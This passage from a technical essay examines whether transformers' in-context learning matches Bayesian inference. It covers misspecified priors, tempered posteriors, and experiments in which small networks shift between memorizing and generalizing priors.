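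The condition becomes harder to satisfy as the hidden Markov model grows. The probabilities of the starting states add up to one, so with a thousand states the smallest is at most 1/1,000, and the start error alone is at least about 10 bits. A short example like "Albert Einstein was German" would have to provide more than that much evidence against every rival concept. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so in-context learning may still succeed when it isn't met, but the theorem doesn't guarantee success for realistic text with short examples.

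If concepts vary continuously, some other concepts are always too close to the prompt concept to satisfy the condition. Xie and colleagues cover this case with two further theorems, which rely on concepts this hard to tell apart also leading to similar predictions. The remaining excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the length of each example.

All three theorems describe the posterior predictive of the training distribution. They show that an exact Bayesian predictor would learn from these unusual prompts, but they apply to a network only if it fits the training distribution exactly, even on text it has almost never seen. In the experiments, accuracy rose with the number and length of examples, as the theory suggests. It stayed low when the prompt concept was missing from the training mixture, which violates well-specification. On one version of the data, a few examples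 gave lower accuracy than none, and accuracy recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unnatural structure initially distracted the model.

### Why a nearly exact fit is not enough

Reizinger and colleagues proved that the theorem does not carry over to models that fit the training distribution almost exactly. They start from the exact Bayesian predictor and change its forecast only after prompts with the structure described above, in which a delimiter follows each of the n examples. For these prompts, they make the two leading answers nearly equally probable, with the wrong answer slightly ahead. If the right answer had a probability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.1, the new values might be 0.44 and 0.46.

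The change produces a gap of 0.47 bits on such a prompt. Its effect on the average loss is this gap times the probability that an ordinary document has the same structure. The document must produce a delimiter in the right place n times, so the probability shrinks exponentially with n. If each delimiter has at most an even chance of falling in the right place, the probability for 20 examples is below one in a million, and the change adds less than 0.0000005 bits to the loss. So for any tolerance and any sufficiently long prompt, some model is within that tolerance of the training distribution and still gives the wrong answer.

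Under the 2021 theorem, in-context learning succeeds as the number of examples grows without limit. But adding examples also makes the prompts less probable under the training distribution, so the training loss constrains a network least in the limit where the theorem applies.

One step of the proof treats the prompt concept's prior probability as zero, which is false for a mixture of five concepts like the one Xie and colleagues used. The conclusion still seems to hold, because their regularity conditions give every transition some probability under the prompt concept. Even under that concept, then, delimiters may fall in the wrong places, and the probability still shrinks exponentially.

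The proof shows that such models exist, but it does not show that training finds them. Reizinger and colleagues note that in practice even fairly small transformers, whose loss is only near the optimum, do learn in context, and they suggest that inductive biases explain the difference. A defender of the Bayesian account could therefore argue that ordinary training favours models that extend Bayes' rule to rare prompts. That may be true, but it is a claim about training, and the identity does not support it.

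A mathematical guarantee for unusual prompts needs an assumption that rules out abrupt changes like these. Wakayama and Suzuki give such a guarantee for regression, covering prompts whose inputs come from a different distribution than in training while the tasks and noise stay the same. The Bayes Gap then changes by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the training and new prompt distributions, which is the least average distance prompts would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant depends on how sharply the network's prediction and the posterior mean can change with the prompt.

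This bound is loose even under favourable conditions. If all functions and predictions lie between −1 and 1, and the network's prediction and the posterior mean each change by at most one unit per unit of change in the prompt, then a distance of 0.1 allows the gap to grow by 0.8, while the largest possible gap is 4. The bound also doesn't apply to prompts with new kinds of task, and it relies on numerical inputs, because a small shift has no clear meaning for words.

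### A fair coin and the wrong prior

A network that followed Bayes' rule perfectly on every prompt could still predict badly if its prior gave no probability to the process that produced the data. Statisticians call a Bayesian model with such a prior misspecified.

*A Research Question* considers a transformer trained on the 2/3 and 1/3 coins and then given tosses of a fair coin. The odds for the 2/3 coin still double each time heads gains one on tails. With either training coin, the lead would grow steadily in one direction, by about one for every three tosses. With a fair coin, it wanders in both directions, and its typical size after T tosses is about the square root of T. After 100 tosses, a typical lead is around 10, which makes the odds about 1,000 to 1 in favor of one of the training coins.

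The posterior therefore comes to strongly favour one of the two coins, although neither produced the tosses. The chance that it gives one of them a probability above 0.99 is 48% after 100 tosses of the fair coin and 94% after 10,000. Which coin it favours is random and can change, because the lead keeps returning to zero, although the waits between returns tend to get longer.

When the posterior is nearly certain, the forecast for heads is close to 2/3 or 1/3. On a fair coin, either forecast has an expected loss of

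½ × log₂(3/2) + ½ × log₂(3) ≈ 1.085 bits

A forecast of 1/2 has a loss of exactly one bit per toss, so the Bayesian forecast's loss is about 0.085 bits per toss higher. The exact Bayesian predictor does slightly better than this over a whole sequence because it forecasts 1/2 whenever the lead is zero, but after 1,000 tosses its expected total loss is still about 73 bits higher than that of a constant forecast of 1/2. The constant forecast doesn't need a third coin because it is the average of the two coins' forecasts under the prior's equal weights. A forecaster who never updated on the tosses would therefore beat one who applied Bayes' rule.

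Training does little to push the network toward either behavior. Suppose a prompt is balanced if 45% to 55% of its tosses are heads. On the two-coin source, about 4 in 10,000 sequences of 200 tosses are balanced, and only about 1 in 100 trillion sequences of 1,000 tosses. A network that forecast 1/2 after every balanced prompt of 200 tosses would have a gap of about 0.08 bits on most of them, but this would add only about 0.00003 bits to its average loss on the next toss.

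### Where misspecified posteriors settle

The fair coin is a special case of a general result. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), a review, credits Berk (1966) with the first analysis of how a posterior behaves under misspecification as data accumulate. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that under suitable conditions the posterior concentrates near the tasks in the prior's support that have the smallest divergence from the true source. They also bounded how quickly this happens.

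The reason is easiest to see with two tasks. Each observation changes the log odds between them by the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. On average, this change equals the difference between the two tasks' divergences from the truth. If the true coin has a bias of 0.6, its divergence is 0.014 bits from the 2/3 coin and 0.214 bits from the 1/3 coin. The log odds for the 2/3 coin therefore grow by an average of 0.2 bits per toss, and after 100 tosses they average 20 bits, or about a million to one. The forecast settles at 2/3, with an average excess log loss of 0.014 bits per toss. The posterior concentrates on the best single task, even though a mixture with a weight of 0.8 on the 2/3 coin would forecast 0.6 exactly.

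With the fair coin, the two divergences are equal at 0.085 bits, so the average change is zero and any remaining change is due to chance. Kleijn and van der Vaart extend their theorem to such ties, but show only that the posterior concentrates near the set of closest tasks, not how it divides among them. They call the situation "somewhat artificial". Ties can't arise when the set of tasks is convex, meaning that any average of tasks is itself a task, because one task is then always closest. The two coins allow a tie because their average, the fair coin, is missing from the prior.

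Ties and near-ties matter in practice. Biologists use Bayesian methods to choose between evolutionary trees, and with large datasets these methods often give implausibly high probabilities to particular trees. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, traced this to the same behaviour: when the competing models are nearly equally wrong, the posterior can put high probability on one of them and very little on the others.

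The posterior doesn't always settle on the closest task. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which it fails to do so even though the prior puts some weight near that task. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, studied ordinary linear regression with a model that assumed constant noise variance, using data in which the variance was not constant. As the sample grew, the posterior moved toward models with more and more variables instead of settling on a good simple one.

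### Tempering the posterior

The usual remedy is to make each observation count for less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, usually between 0 and 1, before multiplying by the prior. Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. In the two-coin problem, the odds become 2 raised to η times the lead. With η = 0.1, a lead of 10 gives odds of 2 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1, and the forecast for heads is 0.556 instead of 0.666. On a fair coin, that forecast's expected excess log loss is 0.009 bits per toss instead of 0.085.

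Tempering slows learning when the prior is right. After 30 tosses of the 2/3 coin, the average lead is 10, so Bayes' rule will typically have identified the coin, while the tempered posterior still gives odds of about 2 to 1. A fixed η only postpones the problem with the fair coin. After 10,000 tosses a typical lead is 100, and with η = 0.1 the odds are again about 1,000 to 1. A good value of η therefore depends on how wrong the model is and how much data there is. Grünwald and van Ommen propose a method, SafeBayes, that learns η from the data. The method tended to select small values when the standard posterior failed to concentrate. They call its results on their data "quite encouraging".

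### A test for the extrapolation claim

Predicting well is the same as predicting like a Bayesian on data from the training source, but not on tosses of a fair coin. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the candidate rules give clearly different forecasts.

| Rule | Forecast for heads | Extra loss on the next toss if the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, two-coin prior | 0.666 | 0.085 bits |
| Tempered posterior, two-coin prior, η = 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.009 bits |
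| Bayes' rule, every bias equally likely | 0.549 | 0.007 bits |
| Fixed half-and-half average | 0.500 | 0 |

A network trained on the two coins supports the extrapolation claim for the two-coin prior if it forecasts about 0.666 here, even though that is the worst forecast in the table. If it forecasts about 0.55, it predicts better, but the claim fails for that prior. The network could still be Bayesian with a prior over every bias, and a longer prompt can test this. After 505 heads in 1,000 tosses, the lead is still 10, so the tempered forecast is still 0.556, whereas the forecast from the prior over every bias falls to 0.505.

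The little evidence so far doesn't favour exact Bayesian behaviour. Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) report in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* that transformers are less prone than Bayes' rule to collapse onto a single component of the training mixture.

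## Experiments with known priors: which prior a trained transformer follows

Several groups have trained small transformers from scratch on data generated from a prior they chose. For each training sequence, a program draws a task from that prior and generates new examples of that task. Sequences almost never repeat, so the network gains nothing by memorizing them, although it may still memorize tasks. The researchers then give the trained network new prompts and compare its predictions with those of the exact Bayesian predictor.

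Most of these experiments use regression, where each task is to learn a function from examples. The training loss is usually squared error, so the optimal prediction is the posterior mean.

### Families of functions

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, made this comparison for many kinds of function, usually with a 12-layer transformer and 500,000 training steps. In one experiment, each task was a linear function of ten inputs and so consisted of ten weights. The first weight was either 3 or −3, with equal probability, and the other nine came from a standard normal distribution. This prior mixes two families of functions, and its posterior mean is

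forecast = β₁ × forecast under family 1 + β₂ × forecast under family 2

where β₁ and β₂ are the posterior probabilities of the families. Suppose that in the first example the first input is 1, the squares of the other nine inputs add up to 9, and the output is 3. Family 1 then expects an output of 3, family 2 expects −3, and both have a variance of 9. The odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of family 1, and the estimate of the first weight moves from 0 to about 2.3. There is no noise, so ten examples determine all ten weights.

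The transformer's error was nearly equal to the exact predictor's at every prompt length. Two predictors can have the same average error and still disagree on every prompt, so Panwar and colleagues also collected the transformer's forecasts for 20 further inputs after each prompt and solved for the ten weights that would produce them. These weights were almost identical to those of the exact posterior mean.

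Panwar and colleagues take this result to mean that a transformer doesn't need to recognise the family before solving the problem, because the formula does both at once. I don't think the experiment supports that, because the formula describes the forecasts, and a network could produce the same forecasts by computing β₁ and β₂ in its early layers and using them later.

The evidence is also weaker for function families whose exact posterior mean is hard to compute. For linear functions with only three nonzero weights, Panwar and colleagues compared the network with Lasso, a regression method that pushes small weights to zero. Lasso gives the most probable weights under a different prior, so agreement with it shows that the network has learned a good method, but not that its predictions match the posterior mean under the training prior.

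### Preference for simple functions

A short prompt usually fits many functions, and Panwar and colleagues tested whether transformers favour the simple ones. They used Fourier series, which are sums of waves of different frequencies. When every training function could contain all ten frequencies, the network's predictions after two examples implied a function with about equal amounts of each. When the training data was a mixture of ten families, with maximum frequencies from 1 to 10, the predictions after short prompts leaned toward low frequencies.

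The difference comes from the training data. Frequency 1 occurs in all ten families and frequency 10 in only one, so the exact posterior also favors low frequencies. When Panwar and colleagues trained a network on data weighted toward high frequencies, its forecasts favored high frequencies. They conclude that transformers add no inductive bias. That conclusion fits these experiments but is too strong in general, because some networks in their later experiments depart from the training prior.

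Bayes' rule can favour a simpler hypothesis even when the prior doesn't. Suppose a coin is either fair or has an unknown bias, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and that these two hypotheses have equal prior probability. After 5 heads in 10 tosses, the observed sequence has probability 1/1,024 under the fair coin and 1/2,772 under the unknown bias. The odds are therefore 2.7 to 1 in favour of the fair coin, even though the other hypothesis includes a bias of exactly 1/2, because the unknown-bias hypothesis puts more of its probability on lopsided sequences. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of the unknown bias. So a network that follows the simplest adequate explanation may only be matching the posterior, and experimenters need to know the exact posterior to tell whether the network has any further preference for simplicity.

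### A finite list of training tasks

In the experiments so far, the program drew a new function for every sequence. Real training data contains a limited number of tasks, and a network might learn those specific tasks or the wider family they came from. Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested which of these happens in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

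Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed set of M tasks, each a list of eight weights, from a standard normal distribution. Every training sequence used one of these tasks, picked at random, and contained 16 examples. Each example's output was the weighted sum of its inputs plus noise with a variance of 0.25.

Two priors are natural here. The memorizing prior is uniform over the M training tasks. This prior generated the training data, so its posterior mean has the lowest possible training loss. The generalizing prior is the normal distribution from which those M tasks were drawn.

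Under the memorizing prior, the posterior mean of the weights is a weighted average of the M tasks' weight vectors. Each task's share is proportional to exp(−S/(2σ²)), where S is the sum of its squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. When σ² = 0.25, a task whose S is larger by 1 has a share about 7.4 times smaller. Under the generalizing prior, the posterior mean is the ridge regression solution, (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X contains the inputs, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with a pull toward zero.

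The two predictors can give very different estimates, even with a single weight. Suppose the training list contains only the weights 0.5 and −1, and the prompt has one example, with an input of 1 and an output of 1. The memorizing predictor estimates the weight at 0.499 and ridge regression at 0.8. After ten such examples, the ridge estimate is 0.976, while the memorizing predictor's estimate is 0.5 and can't go higher. Its prior is misspecified for this prompt, so its posterior concentrates on the closest task in the list.

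### The number of tasks at which the network changes

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely tracked the memorizing predictor's. The transformer did very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its forecasts moved toward those of ridge regression much faster than the memorizing predictor's did. It became much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks and slightly worse on the training tasks.

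Raventós and colleagues then varied the amount of training while keeping the list of tasks fixed. Up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, which they call the task diversity threshold, more sequences per task brought the network closer to the memorizing predictor. Above it, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor had a lower training loss.

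At the threshold, memorizing would have saved the network at least 7 bits of log loss per sequence. With 32,768 equally likely tasks, a Bayesian predictor's extra loss from not knowing the task is at most 15 bits per sequence, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768. The corresponding loss under the normal prior averages about 22 bits over 16 examples. The guaranteed saving disappears only at around four million tasks, so the network did not stop memorizing simply because the two predictors had become the same.

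Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network just needed more training. They trained a smaller network, with a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for 2 million steps instead of 500,000, and the threshold did not move. To test whether the network might be storing the tasks imprecisely, they compared the transformer with a predictor whose prior replaces each task with a narrow normal distribution around it, using the width that worked best on new tasks. From 8,192 tasks upward, the transformer had a lower error on new tasks than this predictor.

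The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights per task, from about 16,000 tasks for 8 weights to about 65,000 for 32. Stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold but also made the forecasts less accurate. Adding layers to the small network raised the threshold. Other groups found different thresholds for tasks with eight weights.

| Experiment | Tasks needed for the generalizing prior |
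|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, 8 layers | between 16,384 and 32,768 |
| Raventós and colleagues, 4 layers | between 2,048 and 4,096 |
| Panwar and colleagues | 4,096 |
| Carroll and colleagues, 2 layers | 362 |

The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Raventós and colleagues looked for the point where the effect of extra training reverses, while the other two groups looked at which predictor the network resembled after training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, also used less noise. But the two results from Raventós and colleagues come from the same kind of data and the same method, and they differ by a factor of about eight, so the threshold depends on the network as well as the data.

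Panwar and colleagues saw the same kind of departure with more complicated tasks. They took the 55 squares and pairwise products of ten inputs and built each family of functions from ten of them, which allows about 29 billion families. When they trained the network on a few dozen families, it did poorly on families it had not seen. As they increased the number to 5,000, its errors on seen and unseen families became almost identical, but its error on the seen ones rose. An exact Bayesian predictor for the 5,000 training families would give zero probability to any other family.

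### Non-Bayesian, or Bayesian under another prior?

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, which is accurate relative to the training prior. But ridge regression is the exact posterior mean under a different prior, so the same network can also be described as Bayesian with the generalizing prior.

Calling the network non-Bayesian assumes that "Bayesian" means using the prior that generated the training data. Under that definition, the claim that the network is Bayesian is precise, and these experiments refute it for large M. But the definition also counts a network as non-Bayesian when its forecasts nearly equal an exact posterior mean under a different prior, which hides the most useful fact about its behaviour.

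We can still describe the network as Bayesian under the generalizing prior, but the identity claim no longer explains its behavior, because the memorizing predictor has the lowest loss and the network doesn't follow it. Something other than the loss must select the generalizing prior, such as the network's limited size or the path of training. Bayes' rule gives a way to update a prior but doesn't explain why training produces that prior.

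With 32,768 tasks, even the shortest training runs contained about 3,900 sequences for each task. A statistician who saw the same tasks recur thousands of times would conclude that the list was finite and memorize it. This counts against the possible defense that the network infers the population of tasks from a sample, as a statistician would.

Describing the network with a different prior isn't just an excuse, though, because the experimenters specified the normal distribution before training and didn't choose it to fit the forecasts. Raventós and colleagues also repeated the experiment with weights drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and found a threshold in the same range. Beyond it, more training again improved the network's forecasts on new tasks. They did not compute the exact posterior mean, so their benchmark was a network trained on an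 unlimited supply of Laplace tasks. The Laplace result makes it less likely that transformers default to ridge regression whatever the data.

I think the second description is better, as long as its users recognize that the choice of prior still needs explaining. The fit claim then holds under the memorizing prior when there are few tasks and under the generalizing prior when there are many. In between, the networks of Panwar and colleagues and of Carroll and colleagues matched neither.

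### Transient generalization

The prior a network follows can also change during training. Panwar and colleagues trained networks on between 2 and about a million tasks and tracked their error on new tasks throughout. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the error first fell to that of ridge regression, then rose as the network moved toward the memorizing predictor. They call this forgetting, though it is now usually called transient generalization. Singh and colleagues had described a similar reversal in 2023. Their transformers first classified items from the examples in the prompt, but later did so from memorized labels and lost the ability to handle new labels.

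Raventós and colleagues measured how many training steps the small network took to come closest to ridge regression before moving away from it. This number grew roughly as M to the power 0.47, where M is the number of training tasks, so four times as many tasks took about twice as long. Near the threshold this pattern broke, and the network kept getting closer to ridge regression until training ended.

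Carroll and colleagues studied the process in more detail, with a two-layer transformer of 2.65 million parameters. Each longer list of training tasks contained the shorter ones, so they could compare all the networks on sequences from the first task, which every network had seen. With few tasks, the forecasts went straight to the memorizing predictor during training. As the number of tasks grew, they came closer to ridge regression before reaching the memorizing predictor. From 362 tasks upward, they went to ridge regression and stayed there.

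Their explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, borrowed from a theory of Bayesian inference over a network's weights. In this theory, each candidate solution has a cost of approximately

n × loss + λ × log n

where n is the number of training samples and λ measures how complex the solution is, roughly as an effective number of parameters. The posterior over weights favours the solution with the lower cost. Since n grows much faster than log n, complexity matters early and accuracy matters late. If memorizing lowers the loss by 0.01 per sample but raises λ by 20, the simpler solution wins until n reaches about 20,000. If memorizing lowers the loss by only 0.005, the switch comes at about 43,000. A longer list of tasks makes the two losses more similar and memorizing more complex, so the switch should come later.

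Carroll and colleagues checked the explanation by estimating λ for their finished networks. As the theory implies, the estimate for networks that memorized rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where transient generalization began. Above 32 tasks, however, the estimate stopped rising, which they take as a sign that these networks may only partly reproduce the memorizing predictor.

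The formula also implies that every network should eventually memorize, however many tasks there are, but networks above the threshold never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that limited capacity, too little training or a loss of flexibility late in training could explain this, but they reach no firm conclusion. They also point out that the threshold may be a case of "non-Bayesian pre-training", because in the theory an ideal learner would apply Bayes' rule to its weights and end up memorizing. The original account instead applies Bayes' rule to the task behind a prompt, with the weights fixed. Wurgaft and colleagues have since modelled both transitions quantitatively.

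Anyone who claims that a transformer's predictions fit a particular prior therefore has to specify the stage of training. In the experiments of Panwar and colleagues, a network trained on 1,024 tasks would have matched the generalizing prior at one point in training but no longer matched it by the end.

### Recovering the prior from the network's own continuations

These studies decide which prior a network follows by comparing its forecasts with those from two candidate priors. As with the coins, different posteriors can give the same forecast. Aswadi and colleagues give a regression example with two weights and one observation, in which both inputs and the output are 1. The posterior mean of the weights is (0.5, 0.5) under both a normal prior and a spike-and-slab prior, which puts much of its probability on weights at or near zero.

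The posteriors are very different. Under the normal prior, both weights are probably moderate. Under the spike-and-slab prior, one weight probably accounts for almost all of the output, but the observation doesn't reveal which. If the next inputs are 1 and −1, both priors give a mean forecast of 0, but the normal prior spreads its probability around 0, whereas the spike-and-slab prior has one peak on each side. A network trained with squared error outputs only the mean, so its forecast for this input would be the same under either prior.

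Predictive Monte Carlo, the method that Aswadi and colleagues used on coins, recovers the distribution over tasks instead. For regression, they draw each new input at random, sample an output from the network's forecast, add the pair to the prompt and repeat. When the sequence is long enough, they fit the weights by ordinary least squares, which gives one draw of the task. As before, draws that start from an empty prompt give the network's implicit prior, and draws that start from a given prompt give its implicit posterior. To sample outputs, they needed a network that forecasts a full distribution, so they divided the outputs into bins and trained with log loss.

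They applied the method to three kinds of task. In the first, linear regression, a network trained on 8 tasks had an implicit prior that matched those 8 tasks rather than the normal distribution. In the second, each sequence was drawn from an urn with 12 possible outcomes in unknown proportions. In the third, the next symbol depended on the current one through an unknown table of probabilities. With few training tasks, the implicit prior again matched the memorizing prior, and so did the implicit posterior on prompts from the training tasks, though less clearly in the third case.

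Both earlier findings also appeared in these distributions. As the number of training tasks grew, the implicit posterior moved away from the memorizing posterior and toward the generalizing one. At intermediate numbers of tasks (32 for regression and urns, 8 for the symbol tables), it approached the generalizing posterior during training and later moved back toward the memorizing one. In the urn experiment, at the prompt length tested, the threshold appeared in the implicit posteriors but not in the ordinary comparison of forecasts. So the two phenomena aren't artefacts of squared error or of comparing mean forecasts.

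On regression prompts from a new task, the implicit posterior of the network trained on 8 tasks matched neither candidate. The network may follow some third rule on such prompts, or the method may break down there. The method assumes that the network's continuations are at least approximately exchangeable in the long run, so that the fitted weights converge to a limit that represents a task. Aswadi and colleagues did not verify this assumption and know of no practical test for it. A match with a known posterior is good evidence by itself, but when the recovered distribution matches nothing, the samples may not describe a posterior at all.

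The memorizing prior also approaches the generalizing one as the number of tasks grows, so the two become hard to tell apart even with a perfect method.

### From known priors to natural text

Experiments with known priors have convincingly established the fit claim under a stated prior for small transformers on simple tasks. They have also refuted it for the memorizing prior in networks above the threshold. Both results depend on the experimenter having specified the list of tasks and the distribution it came from.

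Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a natural text corpus into tasks or measure how diverse those tasks are. Even a complete list of the tasks would not be enough to determine a language model's prior, because networks trained on the same tasks in these experiments followed different priors depending on network size, weight decay strength and training length.

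## Models of training: whether "approximately Bayesian" has testable content

No finite network matches the posterior predictive exactly, so defenders of the Bayesian account usually claim that trained networks are approximately Bayesian. This claim is testable only if they specify how large an error would count against it. For example, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves a theorem about the best possible predictor and claims that real transformers should approach it when they are "sufficiently powerful and well trained". If a network departed from that predictor, a defender could always reply that it was too small or had too little training.

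### Giving the phrase content

The claim that a network is "approximately Bayesian" becomes testable if its advocates state the prior before looking at the network, measure the network's gap to the Bayesian predictor in bits, show that this gap is smaller than the gap of the nearest rival predictor, and derive the remaining deviations from a stated limit on the network's capacity or training.

A gap in bits means little without another predictor to compare against. In the two-coin problem, a forecaster who always answers 1/2 has a gap of at most 0.082 bits per toss, so a network with a gap of 0.05 bits has missed more than half of what it could learn from the prompt. In the experiment with 16 symbols and a hidden code, the natural comparison is the Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing, which had a gap of 0.086 bits. The two-layer transformers came no closer to the exact predictor than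 this one did, while the eight-layer transformers clearly came closer.

Feder and Urbanke designed another test around an alternative Bayesian predictor that uses the frequencies of symbols but not their order. They used sequences of 64 symbols and varied how much the next symbol depends on the current one. At the lowest setting there is no dependence, so the order of past symbols carries no information. At higher settings each symbol has a few likely successors, so when a symbol recurs, raising the probability of whatever followed it before improves prediction. After 64 tokens at a fairly high setting, the exact Bayesian predictor outperformed this alternative by 0.262 bits (standard error 0.027).

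For the transformers, Feder and Urbanke trained one network on ordinary sequences and an identical one on shuffled sequences, from which it could learn frequencies but not copying. The first beat the second by 0.263 bits (standard error 0.028) on the same test. At the lowest setting, where looking for order can only make predictions worse, the exact predictor and the ordinary transformer both did slightly worse than their order-blind counterparts. A network could easily have failed this test by not learning to copy or by copying when it doesn't help.

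The two coins show how a deviation from Bayes can follow from a stated limit. Suppose a network can store the lead of heads over tails only between −2 and 2, so that another head at a stored lead of 2 changes nothing. In a long sequence, a stored lead of 2 is 16 times as likely under the 2/3 coin as under the 1/3 coin, so the best forecast of heads at that lead is 0.647. The long-run average gap to Bayes is about 0.038 bits per toss. If the network can store leads from −5 to 5, the gap is about 0.006 bits. These numbers follow from the limit alone. If a network had a gap of 0.038 bits but sometimes forecast 0.7, this limit would not explain its behavior, because it never produces a forecast above 0.647.

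### Inference over strategies

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to give "approximately Bayesian" testable content. The paper uses rational analysis, an approach from psychology that explains behaviour as the best response to a problem under stated constraints. Its aim is to explain the task diversity threshold and transient generalization, the two changes between the memorizing and generalizing priors described in the previous section.

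Wurgaft and colleagues' model has two levels of inference. The lower level consists of two complete prediction strategies, the memorizing predictor M and the generalizing predictor G, each of which applies Bayes' rule to the prompt with its own prior. The upper level treats training itself as inference about which strategy to use, with the training data as evidence and a higher prior probability for simpler strategies. The trained network's forecast is then the average of M's and G's forecasts, weighted by each strategy's probability after training.

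The derivation starts from Bayes' rule for the two strategies:

odds of M over G = (probability of the training data under M / probability under G) × prior odds

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. M fits the training data better, so each training sequence raises the log odds by ΔL on average, where ΔL is G's average loss minus M's. A learner that made full use of N sequences would therefore add N × ΔL to the log odds.

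Neural networks learn less efficiently than that. Their loss typically follows a power law, exceeding its final value by A/n^α after n training steps. Wurgaft and colleagues sum this excess over N steps, get a total that grows as N^(1−α), and take the effective number of sequences to be γN^(1−α), where γ is a constant. If α is 0.5, four times as much training gives only twice as much evidence.

For the prior, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a predictor. A predictor with complexity K has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where β sets how heavily complexity counts. Suppose M takes 40,000 bits and G takes 10,000. With β = 1, the prior favours G by a factor of 2^30,000, which no realistic amount of training could overcome. With β = 0.5, the factor is 2^100.

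Putting the two parts together gives

log odds of M over G = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

If w is the probability of M implied by these log odds, the predicted forecast is w × M's forecast + (1 − w) × G's forecast. The values below use α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.05 and a complexity term of 10, chosen only to show how the formula behaves.

| Training steps | Evidence term | Log odds of M over G | Weight on M |
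|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.0 | −5.0 | 0.007 |
| 22,500 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 0.076 |
| 40,000 | 10.0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 62,500 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0.924 |
| 90,000 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 0.993 |

Carroll and colleagues proposed the same kind of trade-off, with the simpler G favoured early and the more accurate M later. More training tasks delay the switch from G to M by raising the complexity term and lowering ΔL. In this example, doubling the complexity term alone would move the halfway point from 40,000 steps to 160,000.

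### The assumptions

Wurgaft and colleagues state two assumptions, the power law for loss and the preference for simple strategies, but their formula depends on several more. It allows only two strategies. It also uses a single value of γ, although the derivation defines γ by dividing by the predictor's loss, which differs between M and G and changes with the number of tasks.

The weight w also depends on the amount of training and the number of tasks but not on the prompt. An exact Bayesian with two strategies would update their weights on the prompt as well. If the odds after training were even and the prompt were 100 times as probable under G as under M, the odds would become 100 to 1 in favour of G. This could easily happen with a prompt from a new task. So a network near the halfway point should move toward G as such a prompt gets longer, but the formula keeps the blend fixed. Wurgaft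 and colleagues modelled behaviour only on sequences from the training tasks, where this difference is harder to see, and they list other prompts as future work.

Under exact Bayesian updating, α would be 0 because every training sequence would count in full. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed α from their formula, it predicted memorization much too early. In their model, training data therefore count for less and less as training goes on, much as in the tempered posteriors used for misspecified models. The training they call approximately Bayesian includes a discount that isn't in Bayes' rule, and they have to estimate its size from the networks.

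### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on three kinds of task. In the first, the network sees a sequence of balls drawn from one urn and must predict the next ball. The second is linear regression with noise. In the third, classification, the prompt lists noisy items with labels and ends with an unlabelled copy of one of them. On this task, the memorizing predictor recognises the item from training and doesn't use the labels in the prompt, while the generalizing predictor copies the labels of similar items in the prompt. The number of training tasks ranged from 4 to 4,096.

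For each configuration, they trained 11 networks, each on a different number of tasks, and compared the formula with checkpoints saved throughout training. One configuration can contain more than 900 combinations of number of tasks and training time. They fitted α, β and γ to the networks' forecasts on 80% of the combinations and tested on the rest. They repeated this for 72 configurations, varying the prompt length, task dimension and network width.

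They also measured each network's position between the two predictors, without using the formula. The position is 0 if the network's forecasts match G's and 1 if they match M's.

| Task | Formula's forecasts against the network's | Formula's weight on M against the network's position |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | correlation 0.99 |
| Linear regression | 0.97 (R²) | correlation 0.99 |
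| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | correlation 0.98 |

These figures are impressive for a formula with three adjustable numbers per configuration. The correlations in the last column are especially useful because Wurgaft and colleagues didn't fit the formula to the positions directly. But none of the figures is a gap in bits, and a rank correlation measures only whether two sets of forecasts are in the same order. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have a perfect rank correlation with forecasts of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

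The held-out combinations are also a fairly easy test. They come from the same grid as the fitted ones, so a smooth curve can do well on them by interpolation even if its derivation is wrong. Predicting results at a new network width from parameters fitted at other widths would be a harder test.

The formula also doesn't cover early training, when a network resembles neither predictor. To decide when it starts to apply, Wurgaft and colleagues find the blend of M and G closest to the network and wait until the remaining mismatch is within 10% or 20% of its lowest value, depending on the task. This is a sensible way to define the formula's scope, but it excludes the network's initial approach to G and some of the checkpoints where a blend of two predictors describes the network worst. The weight on M can only rise in the formula, so it explains why a network leaves G but not how it reached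 G.

### Is the complexity term measured independently?

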